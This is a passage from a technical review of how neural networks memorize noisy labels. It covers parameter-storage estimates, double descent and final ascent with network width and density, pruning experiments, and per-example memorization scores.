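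Very deep networks can memorize labels with far fewer parameters. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) constructs one that is 12 units wide and has about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. Its first layers map the inputs to points on a line that are at least 2 apart. The next layers divide the points into about √N groups and attach two very large integers to each group, one listing the positions of its points in binary and the other listing their labels. The remaining layers read the integers piece by piece until a position matches the input, then output the corresponding label.

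This network uses fewer parameters by storing more bits in each one. Vardi and colleagues proved that fitting N examples with N^(1−ε) parameters, for ε between 0 and ½, takes about N^ε bits per parameter, so total storage stays at about N bits. The inputs must also be reasonably far apart; otherwise the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to N.

Yang and Yang (2026) vary both width and depth in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*. A network of width W and depth L can fit any labels once W²L² log W is of the order of N(log(1/δ) + log C), where δ is the smallest distance between two inputs. Doubling the depth therefore helps about as much as doubling the width. But doubling the width quadruples the number of weights, while doubling the depth only doubles it, so deep, narrow networks need the fewest weights. In principle, two networks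 with the same parameter count can differ greatly in how many wrong labels they can fit.

These results all cover the worst case, in which the labels follow no pattern. *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets*, by Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen (2026), instead bounds the network size needed for a particular dataset with two classes. The network is convolutional, its units output only 0 or 1, and shifting a picture never changes its answer. The bound depends on how many balls it takes to cover each class, where each ball is centred on a training example and must stay well short of the nearest centre in the other class. The distance between two pictures is the smallest gap between them over all shifts of one. Two well-separated classes need only a few balls, no matter how many examples they contain. A mislabelled picture will often sit among correctly labelled pictures of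 the same thing, so it needs a small ball of its own, and its neighbours need smaller balls too.

Dirksen and colleagues also built such networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the correct labels, using a randomized algorithm instead of gradient training. On MNIST, each filter in the second layer covered many digits at first, but once the network fitted about 90% of the digits, nearly every further one needed its own filter. On CIFAR-10, this began at about 40%. The construction therefore stores most CIFAR-10 pictures individually even when their labels are right, so it is little help in estimating how many extra parameters wrong labels would take up in a trained network. The built-in invariance does rule out some errors, since the network cannot give different labels to two shifted copies of one picture.

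### Capacity measured with random data

Morris and colleagues measured how much information trained networks store. They generated sequences of 64 tokens, the units of text a language model reads, and drew each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704 bits. They then trained small transformers, the design behind most language models, to predict each token from the ones before it. The models had about 80,000 to 20 million parameters, and they trained each one for a million steps.

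If a trained model gives the correct next token probability p, an ideal compression code based on the model's predictions needs −log₂ p bits for that token. Without the model, the code needs 11 bits. When p is one half, the code needs one bit, so the model has stored the other ten, all of which count as memorization because the tokens are random.

Models stored small datasets completely, but as the dataset grew, the total number of stored bits levelled off. Morris and colleagues took the highest total across dataset sizes as the model's capacity. Capacity rose almost in proportion to the number of parameters, at 3.64 bits each. Individual models trained with 16-bit numbers ranged from 2.86 to 3.94 bits per parameter.

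Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers raised average storage only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Unlike the construction of Vardi and colleagues, gradient training evidently does not pack data into the extra digits, so storage in ordinary trained networks should grow roughly in proportion to parameter count. The image classifiers of Attri and Guth fit this prediction fairly well. The width they needed to fit random labels rose as the 0.4 power of the number of examples. Because the number of weights in a convolutional network grows with the square of its width, the parameter count rose as about the 0.8 power.

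The figure of 3.64 is a lower bound on what these transformers could store, because training may not find the best weights. On the two largest datasets, one model had stored less than its capacity by the end of training, and Morris and colleagues expected it to store more with more passes through the data.

### Why another measurement is much lower

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, applied the same method to even smaller transformers and found a capacity of only 0.785 bits per parameter. They were studying grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it performs well on new data. Each random example had four input tokens and one label, all drawn from 115 values, so a label carried about 6.8 bits. The networks had about 5,500 to 20,700 parameters, and the datasets had 1,000 to 9,300 examples. Capacity again rose linearly with parameter count,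 and the 95% interval for the slope was 0.766 to 0.825 bits per parameter.

Regularization probably explains much of the gap. Song and Ye trained with a strong weight decay of 1.0 and a dropout rate of 0.2. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, which makes it harder for the network to store many unrelated labels. Their training was also much shorter, lasting at most 5,000 passes through a small dataset, or between 10,000 and 95,000 steps. It stopped early if the loss had not improved for 100 passes.

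The form of the data may also matter. In Morris and colleagues' experiment, the model predicts 64 tokens per sequence, while in Song and Ye's, the network predicts one label per example and must combine four tokens to recognize the example.

Neither numerical precision nor the share of parameters in token tables explains Song and Ye's lower figure. They used 32-bit numbers, which should have raised it slightly. Small transformers devote many of their parameters to tables that convert tokens to and from numbers, but the share was even larger in the smallest model that Morris and colleagues tested. About four fifths of its 80,000 parameters were in such a table, and it still stored around four bits per parameter.

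The two experiments differ in all these respects at once, so they cannot show how much each difference contributes. Both figures measure effective capacity, which is how much a network stores under a particular training procedure, not a fixed property of a parameter.

### A worked example

Take 50,000 examples in ten equally common classes and change 40% of the labels at random. Suppose the network already knows the correct class of every example and must store only the errors. With K classes and a share q of changed labels, the information per example is

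$$-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)+q\log_2(K-1)$$

The first two terms give the number of bits needed to record which labels are wrong, 0.97 per example at 40% noise. The last term gives the number needed to record which of the nine wrong classes each mislabeled example received, another 1.27 per example. The total is 2.24 bits per example, or about 112,000 bits for the whole dataset. The next table shows how many parameters this would fill at each of the two measured rates.

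| Noise | Bits per example | Total bits | Parameters at 3.64 bits each | Parameters at 0.785 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 10% | 0.79 | 39,000 | 11,000 | 50,000 |
| Symmetric, 20% | 1.36 | 68,000 | 19,000 | 86,000 |
| Symmetric, 40% | 2.24 | 112,000 | 31,000 | 143,000 |
| Symmetric, 80% | 3.26 | 163,000 | 45,000 | 208,000 |
| Pair-flip, 40% | 0.97 | 49,000 | 13,000 | 62,000 |

Pair-flip errors take less than half as much storage as symmetric errors at the same noise rate, because the correct class determines the wrong one and the network only has to store which examples are mislabeled. A network too small to memorize symmetric noise could therefore still memorize pair-flip noise.

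These figures only illustrate the order of magnitude, because both rates come from transformers trained on random tokens, not image classifiers. Other networks may store less. In the double-descent experiment of Belkin and colleagues, a network with one hidden layer needed about 40,000 parameters to fit the labels of 4,000 images of digits from ten classes. Those labels hold at most 13,300 bits, or about a third of a bit per parameter. At that rate, 40% symmetric noise on 50,000 examples would take up about 340,000 parameters.

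Even so, the errors take up few parameters compared with the networks people normally train. The smallest network in the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues had 1.2 million parameters, about eight times the 143,000 that the errors take up. To leave no room for the errors, a practitioner would have to shrink such a network roughly eightfold or more. The remaining parameters would also have to store what the network needs to recognize the classes, so accuracy may fall well before the errors stop fitting.

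### Memorization slows before the room runs out

A smaller network can also resist wrong labels by taking longer to store them. Song and Ye recorded how many passes through the data a transformer needed to fit 99% of a set of random labels. The time depended mainly on f, the information in the labels divided by the network's estimated capacity. Over the range they tested, from about 0.02 to 0.51, it was close to

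$$12.07\,e^{11.1f}$$

By this formula, a network needs about 190 passes when the labels fill a quarter of its capacity. Halving the network's size doubles f to one half and makes training take sixteen times as long, about 3,100 passes. With a fixed training schedule, the smaller network might therefore leave many random labels unfitted, even though it has room for twice as many labels as it is given.

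A network with room to memorize its training data does not always do so before it learns to generalize. Song and Ye trained transformers on division modulo a prime number p, a form of arithmetic that uses only the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1. With p = 113, they trained on half of all possible problems, or about 6,300 examples. Storing the answers as if they were random would take about 43,000 bits, or 55,000 parameters at 0.785 bits each. The smallest transformers that solved the task were slightly below this size, so they had learned something more compact than a list of answers. Somewhat larger transformers had room for the whole list but still learned to answer new problems as soon as they fitted the training examples.

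Grokking appeared consistently only in networks large enough to memorize the training data about as fast as they learned the rule. The size at which memorizing and learning the rule took equal time was larger than the size at which grokking began, which was about a third smaller, but the two sizes ranked the ten primes in almost exactly the same order. All the training labels were correct, so the experiment shows which solution a network reaches first, but not how it handles wrong labels.

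### Whether stored errors crowd out the rule

Storing errors might make a network learn the rule less well, even if it has room for both. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies this using a problem that can be solved mathematically. Each input is a list of d independent Gaussian numbers, and a hidden linear rule sorts most of the training examples into two classes. The remaining fraction, ε, are "facts", whose class is decided by a coin toss. Half the coin tosses agree with the rule by chance, so if 20% of the examples are facts, 10% of the labels are wrong.

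The learner sees only the labels and cannot tell facts from the rest, so its training data are the same as in ordinary learning with symmetric noise. Farné and colleagues score it differently, however. They count the new inputs on which it departs from the rule and, separately, the facts it gets wrong.

When 10% of the training examples are facts, meaning examples with random labels, and there are about 2.2 training examples per input dimension, even the best possible learner errs on 20.1% of new inputs. A linear classifier trained on squared error comes close, at 20.8% with the best ridge penalty. But no penalty gives it both a low error on new inputs and good recall of the facts, because a linear classifier that follows the rule has no capacity left to store random labels. Models that pass the input through many fixed random features can do better on both. Adding features reduces the trade-off,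 and only models above a certain number of features can fit every fact.

Extra width helps because a random-feature model has a part that is linear in the input and a part that is not. The linear part captures the rule, while the nonlinear part can single out individual examples. Let μ₁ and μ⋆ measure the strengths of the linear and nonlinear parts. For infinitely wide models trained on squared error, the ridge penalty that gives the lowest error on new inputs is

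$$\lambda=A\mu_1^2-\mu_\star^2,\qquad A=\frac{\pi}{2r^2}-1$$

where r = 1 − ε is the share of examples labelled by the rule. If this value is negative, the best penalty is as close to zero as possible. The nonlinear part thus does the work of a ridge penalty, and the stronger it is, the less explicit penalty the model needs. If the two terms are equal, the model fits every fact and also reaches the lowest error that any model of this kind can achieve. With a weaker nonlinear part, it can reach the same error only by forgetting some facts. With a stronger one, it remembers them all but learns the rule less well.

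Random labels reduce accuracy whether or not the model stores them. When the number of examples per dimension, α, is large, the error on new inputs falls as c/√α, where c is 0.24 with no facts and 0.38 when facts make up 20% of the examples. Neither the ridge penalty nor the choice of random features changes c, so forgetting the facts would bring little benefit here. The best possible learner's error falls faster, as 1/α, and Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can match it while remembering the facts.

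They also tried this with real pictures, using 6,144 CIFAR-10 training images of cats, dogs and cars. They labeled the cats and dogs correctly and assigned each of the 1,228 cars to "cat" or "dog" at random. After training convolutional networks without weight decay, they froze everything except the final layer and refitted that layer with a range of ridge penalties. When the frozen layers were random instead of trained, the network with the best penalty for new cats and dogs got many of the cars' assigned labels wrong. Training a two-layer network reduced this conflict between classifying new pictures and memorizing the cars. In a four-layer network with a similar number of parameters, the final layer that did best on new pictures also gave every car its random label.

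This is good evidence that a network can store arbitrary labels without losing the rule, but the cars make the task easier than ordinary label noise. They look unlike cats and dogs, so a network can treat them separately, whereas a cat labelled "dog" resembles the pictures on which the network must apply the rule.

### A rule hidden behind the errors

Errors can also hide a rule that the network has learned. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* examines this with addition modulo 113, where errors and correct answers have the same kinds of input. Its two-layer networks had from 17 to 4,097 hidden units and trained for 200,000 passes on half of the 12,769 possible sums, with a chosen share of the answers replaced by wrong ones. Once the networks were large enough to fit all the labels, adding units generally improved or maintained accuracy on new sums. With stronger weight decay,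 networks had to be larger to fit all the labels.

The networks' own accuracy on new sums was poor when 80% of the training answers were wrong. Lack of capacity does not explain this in the larger networks. The wrong answers contain about 39,000 bits, according to the formula in the worked example, adapted to 113 classes. Storing them would take about 50,000 parameters at the lower of the two measured rates, and the widest network had 1.4 million.

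The weights nevertheless contained the rule. In a network that has learned modular addition, each hidden unit's weights rise and fall like a wave across the numbers 0 to 112. The researchers kept the strongest frequency in each unit and deleted the rest. Even after training with 80% wrong answers, the filtered networks answered new sums almost perfectly, which they had not done before filtering. The deleted part carried most of the memorized errors. Filtering requires knowing in advance that waves solve the problem, which nobody knows for photographs.

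The method worked less completely on a transformer. Before filtering, the transformer fitted all the training labels, both correct and wrong, and got 76.8% of new sums right. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer reduced the share of wrong labels it reproduced to 36.8% and raised its accuracy on new sums to 87.8%.

Shrinking a trained network by removing whole units helped much less than filtering. The researchers ranked units either by how strongly each could influence the output or by how wave-like its weights were, a score also used in *To grok or not to grok* (Doshi et al., 2024), a study of how noise and regularization affect arithmetic tasks. Keeping only the highest-ranked units improved accuracy on new sums, mainly when noise was light, but never came close to the result of filtering the full network. The same units hold parts of the rule and parts of the errors,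 so removing units removes some of both.

### Errors and exceptions use the same room

Some labels that look like errors are correct. Farné and colleagues give the example of English past tenses, where a learner can work out "jumped" from a rule but has to memorize "went". Nothing in their model's training data distinguishes such exceptions from label noise.

A limit on storage cannot separate wrong labels from correct labels on unusual pictures either. Suppose that, besides the 20,000 wrong labels of the worked example, the dataset holds 2,000 correctly labelled pictures that resemble nothing else in it. If the network were shrunk until it had room for only 2,000 isolated labels, and training treated all 22,000 alike, it would keep only about one in eleven of the correct ones.

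## Controlled experiments: changing network size under label noise

According to the storage estimates, a network would have to be very small before it could no longer store the wrong labels. Researchers can test whether smaller networks do better at the sizes people train by adding known errors to a dataset and varying the network's size. These experiments have had mixed results. Most report error on clean test data, and few record how many of the wrong labels each network learned.

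### Beyond the error peak, larger networks do better

The best-known evidence for large networks comes from *Deep Double Descent*. Nakkiran and colleagues trained 18-layer residual networks (ResNets), which are convolutional networks with shortcuts that skip some layers, at different widths. The first group of layers had k channels, the convolutional counterpart of units, and later groups had 2k, 4k and 8k. The widest network had k = 64, the standard width. On CIFAR-10, they changed up to 20% of the labels to random incorrect ones and trained each network for 4,000 passes through the data. They used image augmentation but no weight decay or dropout.

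With noisy labels, the networks showed double descent, and test error peaked below the standard width. More noise moved the peak to wider networks, because irregular labels take more capacity to fit. Image augmentation and extra training examples also moved it to wider networks. At some widths, four times as many examples brought no improvement, because the peak had moved to those widths. A small network chosen on a pilot sample could therefore be the worst-performing size on the full dataset.

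Five-layer convolutional networks also showed the peak at 10% and 20% noise, and the peak remained with weight decay in a test at 20%. On CIFAR-100, a peak appeared without any added noise. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore think label noise is just one way to make a task harder for a network to represent.

They measured training error on all the labels together. Beyond the peak, this error was close to zero, so the networks had memorized nearly all the wrong labels, yet they still improved with width. For networks narrower than those at the peak, the overall error is ambiguous. With 20% noise, a training error of 20% could mean that a network fits every correct label and no wrong ones, or that it fits 80% of the correct labels and 80% of the wrong ones.

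The peak often disappears if training stops when test error is lowest, because the networks then never fit all the labels. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests this may be why studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size generally show no double descent. But stopping early is not always best, since with 10% noise, some of Nakkiran and colleagues' large networks had a lower test error at the end of training than at their earlier minimum.

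*Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) likewise found that larger networks did better and that label noise raised the peak and moved it to larger networks. It also notes that the peak does not appear for every network and task.

### Many wrong labels for each correct one

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept every correctly labelled example and added α randomly labelled examples for each one. A random label could be correct by chance, so with ten classes, α = 10 makes about 82% of all labels wrong and α = 100 makes about 89% wrong.

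On MNIST with α = 100, a four-layer convolutional network classified 91% of the test digits correctly, compared with 40% for a perceptron, which has no hidden layer. On CIFAR-10 with α = 10, a 101-layer ResNet reached 85% accuracy, and its accuracy fell more slowly with noise than that of smaller convolutional networks. Rolnick and colleagues conclude that larger architectures tend to tolerate more noise.

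However, the networks differed in design as well as size. Convolution suits images regardless of the number of parameters, so the gap between the convolutional network and the perceptron is weak evidence about the effect of capacity alone. Testing the effect of size would require comparing wide and narrow versions of one design.

The way Rolnick and colleagues added noise also limits what the experiment can show about memorization. They reused the same images, so each picture appeared once with its correct label and many times with random ones. A network that gives one answer per picture cannot fit contradictory labels. At best, it can learn how often each label occurs with that picture. In a check on 2,500 correctly labelled digits, accuracy was almost the same when they put the random labels on new images instead, so the repetition may not have affected test accuracy much. But they did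 not measure how many wrong labels any network had learned.

Rolnick and colleagues' experiments clearly show how much the number of correct examples matters. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, their convolutional network needed about 2,000 correct labels at α = 10 and about 10,000 at α = 50. In most other noise experiments, each wrong label replaces a correct one, so the number of correct examples falls as the noise rises. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct examples did more damage than adding wrong ones.

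### When wider networks get worse again

Xue and colleagues tested whether the final ascent, which their Theorem 3.1 predicts for a simple linear network, also occurs in ordinary networks. They trained two-layer networks on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and 34-layer ResNets.

Xue and colleagues trained some networks to minimize squared error and others to minimize cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, which is high when a network gives the correct label a low probability. For the squared-error runs, they split the training set into 20 parts for MNIST and five for CIFAR-10, and trained a separate network on each part. This let them measure how much predictions varied from one training sample to another, but each network was trained on only 3,000 digits or 10,000 photographs.

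The table gives the conditions under which they did and did not find a final ascent in test loss as width increased.

| Dataset and loss | Training examples | Noise | Weight decay | Final ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, squared error | 10,000 | 20% symmetric | 0.0005 | No |
| CIFAR-10, squared error | 10,000 | 20% symmetric | 0.001 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 50,000 | 40% symmetric | 0.0005 | No |
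| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 50,000 | 30% asymmetric | 0.0005 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 2,500 | 60% symmetric | 0.001 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 10,000 | 60% symmetric | 0.001 | No |
| MNIST, squared error | 3,000 | 60% symmetric | 0.001 | Yes |
| MNIST, squared error | 30,000 | 60% symmetric | 0.001 | No |

The final ascent appeared with as little as 20% label noise, but on CIFAR-10 this required training on a fifth of the data with the stronger weight decay. Halving the weight decay produced ordinary double descent instead. Training on more data also removed the final ascent, as the theory predicts. Vision transformers followed the same pattern.

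With 10,000 photographs and a weight decay of 0.001, the final ascent appeared at 20% noise under squared error but not at 60% under cross-entropy. The squared-error networks also trained for 1,000 passes instead of 500. So 20% is not a general threshold for the final ascent, and the training procedure can matter more than a threefold difference in noise.

Asymmetric noise made the final ascent stronger on CIFAR-10, but it is unclear how many labels were wrong at the "30%" noise level. The scheme changes labels in only five of the ten classes. It relabels some trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes and deer as horses, and swaps labels between cats and dogs. Xue and colleagues define the noise level as the fraction of the training set that is mislabelled. By that definition, 60% of the labels in those five classes would be wrong, so a network that learned the most common label for trucks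 would call them automobiles. In the usual version of the scheme, 30% of the labels in each affected class are wrong, or 15% of all labels. On CIFAR-100, where the noise moves labels within groups of five related classes, asymmetric noise had no obvious extra effect.

In each of these sweeps, weight decay stayed fixed as the networks widened. They therefore do not test whether choosing the best weight decay for each width would remove the final ascent, as ridge regression theory suggests it should.

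### Loss can rise without accuracy falling

The final ascent is a rise in test loss, which can happen without the network making more mistakes. Suppose one network classifies 90% of test pictures correctly but gives the true class a probability of 1% when it is wrong. Ignoring the small loss on correct predictions, its cross-entropy is 0.10 × ln 100, or 0.46. If a second network classifies 88% correctly and gives the true class a probability of 20% when it is wrong, its cross-entropy is 0.12 × ln 5, or 0.19. The first network is more accurate but has more than twice the loss because it is more confident in its mistakes.

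A network that memorizes wrong labels might well become overconfident in this way. Xue and colleagues plotted both loss and accuracy against width, but they state their findings about width in terms of loss and report no matching fall in accuracy. The final ascent is a reason for concern when people rely on a classifier's probabilities, for example to decide which cases a doctor should review, but it is weaker evidence for a narrow network when they need only the most likely class.

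Width may also affect how sharply a network's output changes with its input. Xue and colleagues trained small convolutional networks to tell dogs from airplanes and calculated an upper limit on this sensitivity for each network. As the networks widened, the limit fell when the labels were correct but rose with 40% label noise. The rise is at odds with a common explanation of the second descent, that larger networks can fit the data in simpler ways. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), for example, explains that larger models in the second descent fit the training data about equally well but can be more compressible. However, the upper limit can be far above a network's actual sensitivity, so the result only suggests that noise reverses the relationship between size and simplicity.

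### Robust training methods make the final ascent stronger

Xue and colleagues also tried ELR and DivideMix, two methods that reduce the influence of labels likely to be wrong. They were surprised to find that such robust methods can make the final ascent more pronounced, as stronger weight decay does. They attribute this to the methods acting as a form of strong regularization. With ELR, the final ascent appeared on the full CIFAR-10 dataset at 40% symmetric noise. Ordinary training had shown no final ascent at 60% noise, even with a fifth of the data.

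Some of the difference between ELR and ordinary training may come from the training schedule. The ELR networks trained for 120 passes with an initial learning rate of 0.02, while the ordinary networks trained for 500 passes starting at 0.1. The comparison also does not show that ELR does worse than ordinary training at any given width, because a method can make the final ascent steeper by lowering the loss at intermediate widths, as with weight decay.

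Shrinking a network and changing its training can work together, so they aren't strict alternatives. Xue and colleagues report that removing a suitable share of the weights improved the results of both robust methods, which were among the best available at the time.

### Removing weights at random

Xue and colleagues also lowered density by fixing a random set of weights at zero. They did not use a trained network to select the weights, so any benefit came from having fewer trainable weights.

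With little noise, keeping more weights was better, both on MNIST with clean labels and on CIFAR-10 with 20% noise. At 50% noise on MNIST and 40% on CIFAR-10, keeping an intermediate fraction of the weights gave the lowest test loss.

Xue and colleagues found the same with real label errors. Red Stanford Cars is a collection of car photographs in which some pictures come from web searches and do not match their labels. They used the versions with nominal noise of 40% and 80%, but many of the web pictures were no longer available, so the actual rates were about 29% and 71%. They trained an Inception-ResNet and varied only its density, because its width is hard to change. At both noise levels, an intermediate density gave the lowest test loss.

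The noisier set had 1,675 correctly labelled pictures and 4,008 wrongly labelled ones. The dataset covers 196 kinds of car, so there were fewer than nine correct examples per class on average. The theory would predict a strong final ascent under these conditions, but a larger collection with the same share of errors might not show one.

When Xue and colleagues varied width and density together on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks with the lowest loss were wide and had very low density, and the best width increased as density fell. The sparsest networks also had the highest accuracy, whereas the evidence for reducing width comes from loss alone. A convolutional network that is made four times as wide but keeps only a sixteenth of its weights trains about as many weights as the original. Removing weights can therefore be a better way to limit capacity than narrowing every layer.

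Reducing density also did more than strengthen weight decay, which is its only effect in the simplified network of Theorem 3.2. Xue and colleagues checked this with a ResNet of width 16 on CIFAR-10 at 50% label noise. They varied the density at a fixed weight decay, then varied the weight decay at full density. Both loss curves were U-shaped, but changing density reached a lower minimum than changing weight decay. They tested only one width and one noise level, so the result does not show how a much wider network with well-chosen weight decay would compare.

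Zeroed weights save memory and computation only if the software and hardware can take advantage of them. Removing weights at random may therefore reduce memory and computation by less than it reduces the number of trained weights.

### Pruning trained networks

Pruning usually starts from a trained network and removes the weights that seem least important. In *Sparse Double Descent*, He, Xie and colleagues (2022) pruned a network in stages, from full density until almost no weights were left. In each round, they trained the network, removed the 20% of remaining weights closest to zero, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and trained again. Eleven rounds leave about 9% of the weights.

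The pruning experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Most runs used symmetric noise at 20%, 40% or 80%, and some used class-dependent noise. At first, pruning changed little, because the network still had plenty of weights to fit the training labels. Near the interpolation threshold, test accuracy fell even though training accuracy stayed high. Further pruning lowered training accuracy, and test accuracy recovered, generally once more than 90% of the weights had been removed. With still more pruning, both training and test accuracy collapsed.

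Moderate pruning can therefore be worse than no pruning. With more label noise, the dip began at a higher density and the recovery generally came at a lower one, which widened the range of sizes to avoid. The same dip appeared when weights were removed at random and when the pruned network was retrained in a different way. It was hard to detect when the labels were clean.

After training a heavily pruned network, He and colleagues also restored the missing weights, set them to zero, and continued training with a small learning rate. The network soon overfitted severely, so training under the size limit had not led it to a solution that would last without the limit. This is good evidence that the lack of capacity had been limiting the overfitting.

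The dip and recovery appear when accuracy is measured after the last training pass. When He and colleagues instead took the best accuracy from any pass, it generally rose as they pruned, with only a slight drop near the threshold, until it fell at very low density. So with well-timed stopping, pruning still helped somewhat, and moderate pruning did almost no harm.

The evidence He and colleagues give about memorization is indirect, because they measured training accuracy on correct and wrong labels together. A fall in training accuracy could therefore come from either kind. In the range where test accuracy recovers, the most likely explanation is that the networks stopped fitting wrong labels while still fitting most correct ones.

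### ResNet18 against ResNet50

Cheng and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger standard network, ResNet18 and ResNet50, at very high noise. They trained both on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise for 100 passes and recorded the best test accuracy from any pass.

| Labels changed | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 45.57% | 38.74% | 6.83 points |
| 85% | 33.06% | 30.54% | 2.52 points |

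They take this as support for their argument that a network with lower capacity does better at high noise. But the networks differ in more than capacity. ResNet50 has 50 layers instead of 18, and its blocks have three convolutions instead of two. The gap could reflect how easily each design trains on almost random labels. Both networks also used batches of 64 and the same learning rates, which may have suited ResNet50 less well. Rolnick and colleagues had found that heavy noise favours larger batches and lower learning rates.

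ResNet18 has enough room to store the wrong labels, so limited capacity cannot explain its advantage. It has about 11 million parameters, and storing the wrong labels from 80% symmetric noise on this dataset would take only about 208,000, even at the lower of the two measured storage rates. Late memorization is not a good explanation either, because the accuracy is taken from the best pass and any later damage doesn't affect it. The smaller network learned more from very noisy labels, but Cheng and colleagues did not measure memorization in this test, so the result does not show that it memorized fewer of them.

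The gap also narrowed as noise increased, although their argument suggests that the smaller network's advantage should grow. This is weak evidence against it, because both networks were approaching the 10% accuracy of random guessing and had less room to differ.

### Counting the wrong labels separately

In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) measured memorization directly. They trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels changed, and tracked the correctly labelled and mislabelled pictures separately throughout training. They trained the largest network for 100,000 passes through the data and the other two for a million each. The parameter counts below are calculated from the layer sizes.

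| Hidden layers | Parameters | Test loss after the early phase |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.7 million | Rose |
| 4 | 9.2 million | Levelled off |
| 6 | 14.4 million | Rose, then fell after about 7,000 passes |

All three networks ended up fitting the correct and wrong labels about equally well, which agrees with the storage estimates. By the formula used there, storing the errors takes about 92,000 bits. That would fill about 117,000 parameters at the lower measured rate, and even the smallest network had around 30 times that many.

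Size did affect how quickly the networks learned the wrong labels. The loss on those labels began to fall steeply after about 1,000 passes in the two larger networks, but only after about 30,000 in the smallest. The smallest network eventually memorized the wrong labels too, but it would have seemed to resist them if Kubo and colleagues had stopped training at 10,000 passes.

Only the largest network recovered from overfitting, so fitting all the labels was not enough to produce the second descent. To find out why, Kubo and colleagues compared, for each class, a layer's average activity on correctly labelled pictures with its average activity on mislabelled pictures of the same thing. The two averages grew further apart in the later layers as the networks learned the errors, though less so in the smallest network. This separation may help a large network keep errors from worsening its other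 predictions. But the middle network separated the two groups about as well as the largest one and had no second descent, so separation cannot be the whole explanation.

Their networks differ in both depth and width, so it is unclear which of the two mattered. Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, also tracked how networks learn wrong labels, using a small convolutional network, a ResNet18 and vision transformers. The gradients of all these networks changed in a similar way as the networks memorized errors, both with planted noise and with mistakes by human annotators. However, Bathula and Joshi did not vary size within one design, so their results cannot show whether smaller networks memorize less.

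### Why the results disagree

The experiments changed different things and recorded their results at different moments, so many of the apparent contradictions are not real ones.

| Experiment | What varied | Noise | When measured | Was the fit to wrong labels measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double descent in ResNets | Width | Up to 20%, symmetric | Mainly at the end of training | Only as part of overall training error |
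| Random labels added to clean data | Whole architecture | Up to 89% of labels wrong | After choosing the best learning rate | No |
| Final ascent | Width or density | Symmetric, asymmetric and real errors | After a fixed training schedule | No |
| Sparse double descent | Density | 20% to 80%, three types | Last pass and best pass | Only as part of overall training accuracy |
| ResNet18 and ResNet50 | Depth and block type | 80% and 85%, symmetric | Best pass | No |
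| Three fully connected networks | Depth and width | 30%, symmetric | Throughout training | Yes |

Nakkiran and colleagues found that the widest networks did well, while Xue and colleagues found that they could do worse than narrower ones. But Nakkiran and colleagues trained their ResNets on 50,000 examples with at most 20% noise and no weight decay, conditions under which Xue and colleagues would expect little or no final ascent. They also tested no ResNet18 wider than the standard one, so they would have missed any ascent at larger widths.

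The results differ more at very high noise. With about 80% of labels wrong, Rolnick and colleagues' 101-layer ResNet reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while Cheng and colleagues' ResNet50 reached 39%. Much of this gap comes from the number of correct labels. Rolnick and colleagues kept all 50,000 and added 500,000 random ones, whereas Cheng and colleagues had 10,000 correct labels left. The formula for the effective number of clean examples gives roughly 4,500 for the larger dataset and 617 for the smaller. It assumes that every example is independent, but the larger dataset repeats pictures, so its figure is only a rough guide. Even so, the comparison shows that the noise percentage alone is not enough to judge how hard the learning problem is, or whether a large network will perform well on it.

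The stopping rule can change an experiment's conclusion. A network slightly too small for its data looks bad after the last pass, because it has barely managed to fit the wrong labels and does worse on everything else as a result. At its best pass, it may look as good as a larger one. A much smaller network may appear to resist errors because training ended before it had learned them. Separating these cases would require varying only width or density, training until training accuracy stopped changing, and counting the correct and wrong labels separately at every size. The sizes tested would also have to go down to roughly 100,000 parameters, where the storage estimates suggest that networks would start to lack the capacity to memorize all of CIFAR-10's wrong labels.

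## Per-example measurements: what a smaller network gives up

Most of the experiments with planted noise measured how well networks of different sizes did overall. Memorization scores are more detailed, showing which training examples a network can label only after training on them. Researchers have calculated these scores for ordinary datasets, which contain some wrong labels and many correct but unusual examples. A smaller network memorizes fewer of both, and much of the harm from limiting capacity comes from not memorizing the unusual examples.

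### Estimating the scores

Feldman and Zhang estimate memorization scores efficiently by training many networks on random 70% subsets of the data, then comparing the networks trained on an example with those that were not. Each training run therefore counts towards the score of every example.

With 400 runs, each using 70% of the data, about 280 networks are trained on a given picture and 120 are not. The standard deviation of the estimated score is then at most about 0.055, or 0.017 with 4,000 runs. The estimates run somewhat high because each network is trained without the full dataset. If a picture has one close match in the dataset, about 30% of the runs that leave out the picture will also leave out the match.

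Even this shortcut takes about 16,000 hours on a single graphics processor. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* reports in its supplement that training a ResNet50 on CIFAR-100 takes 90 seconds per pass, and the shortcut involves 4,000 runs of 160 passes each.

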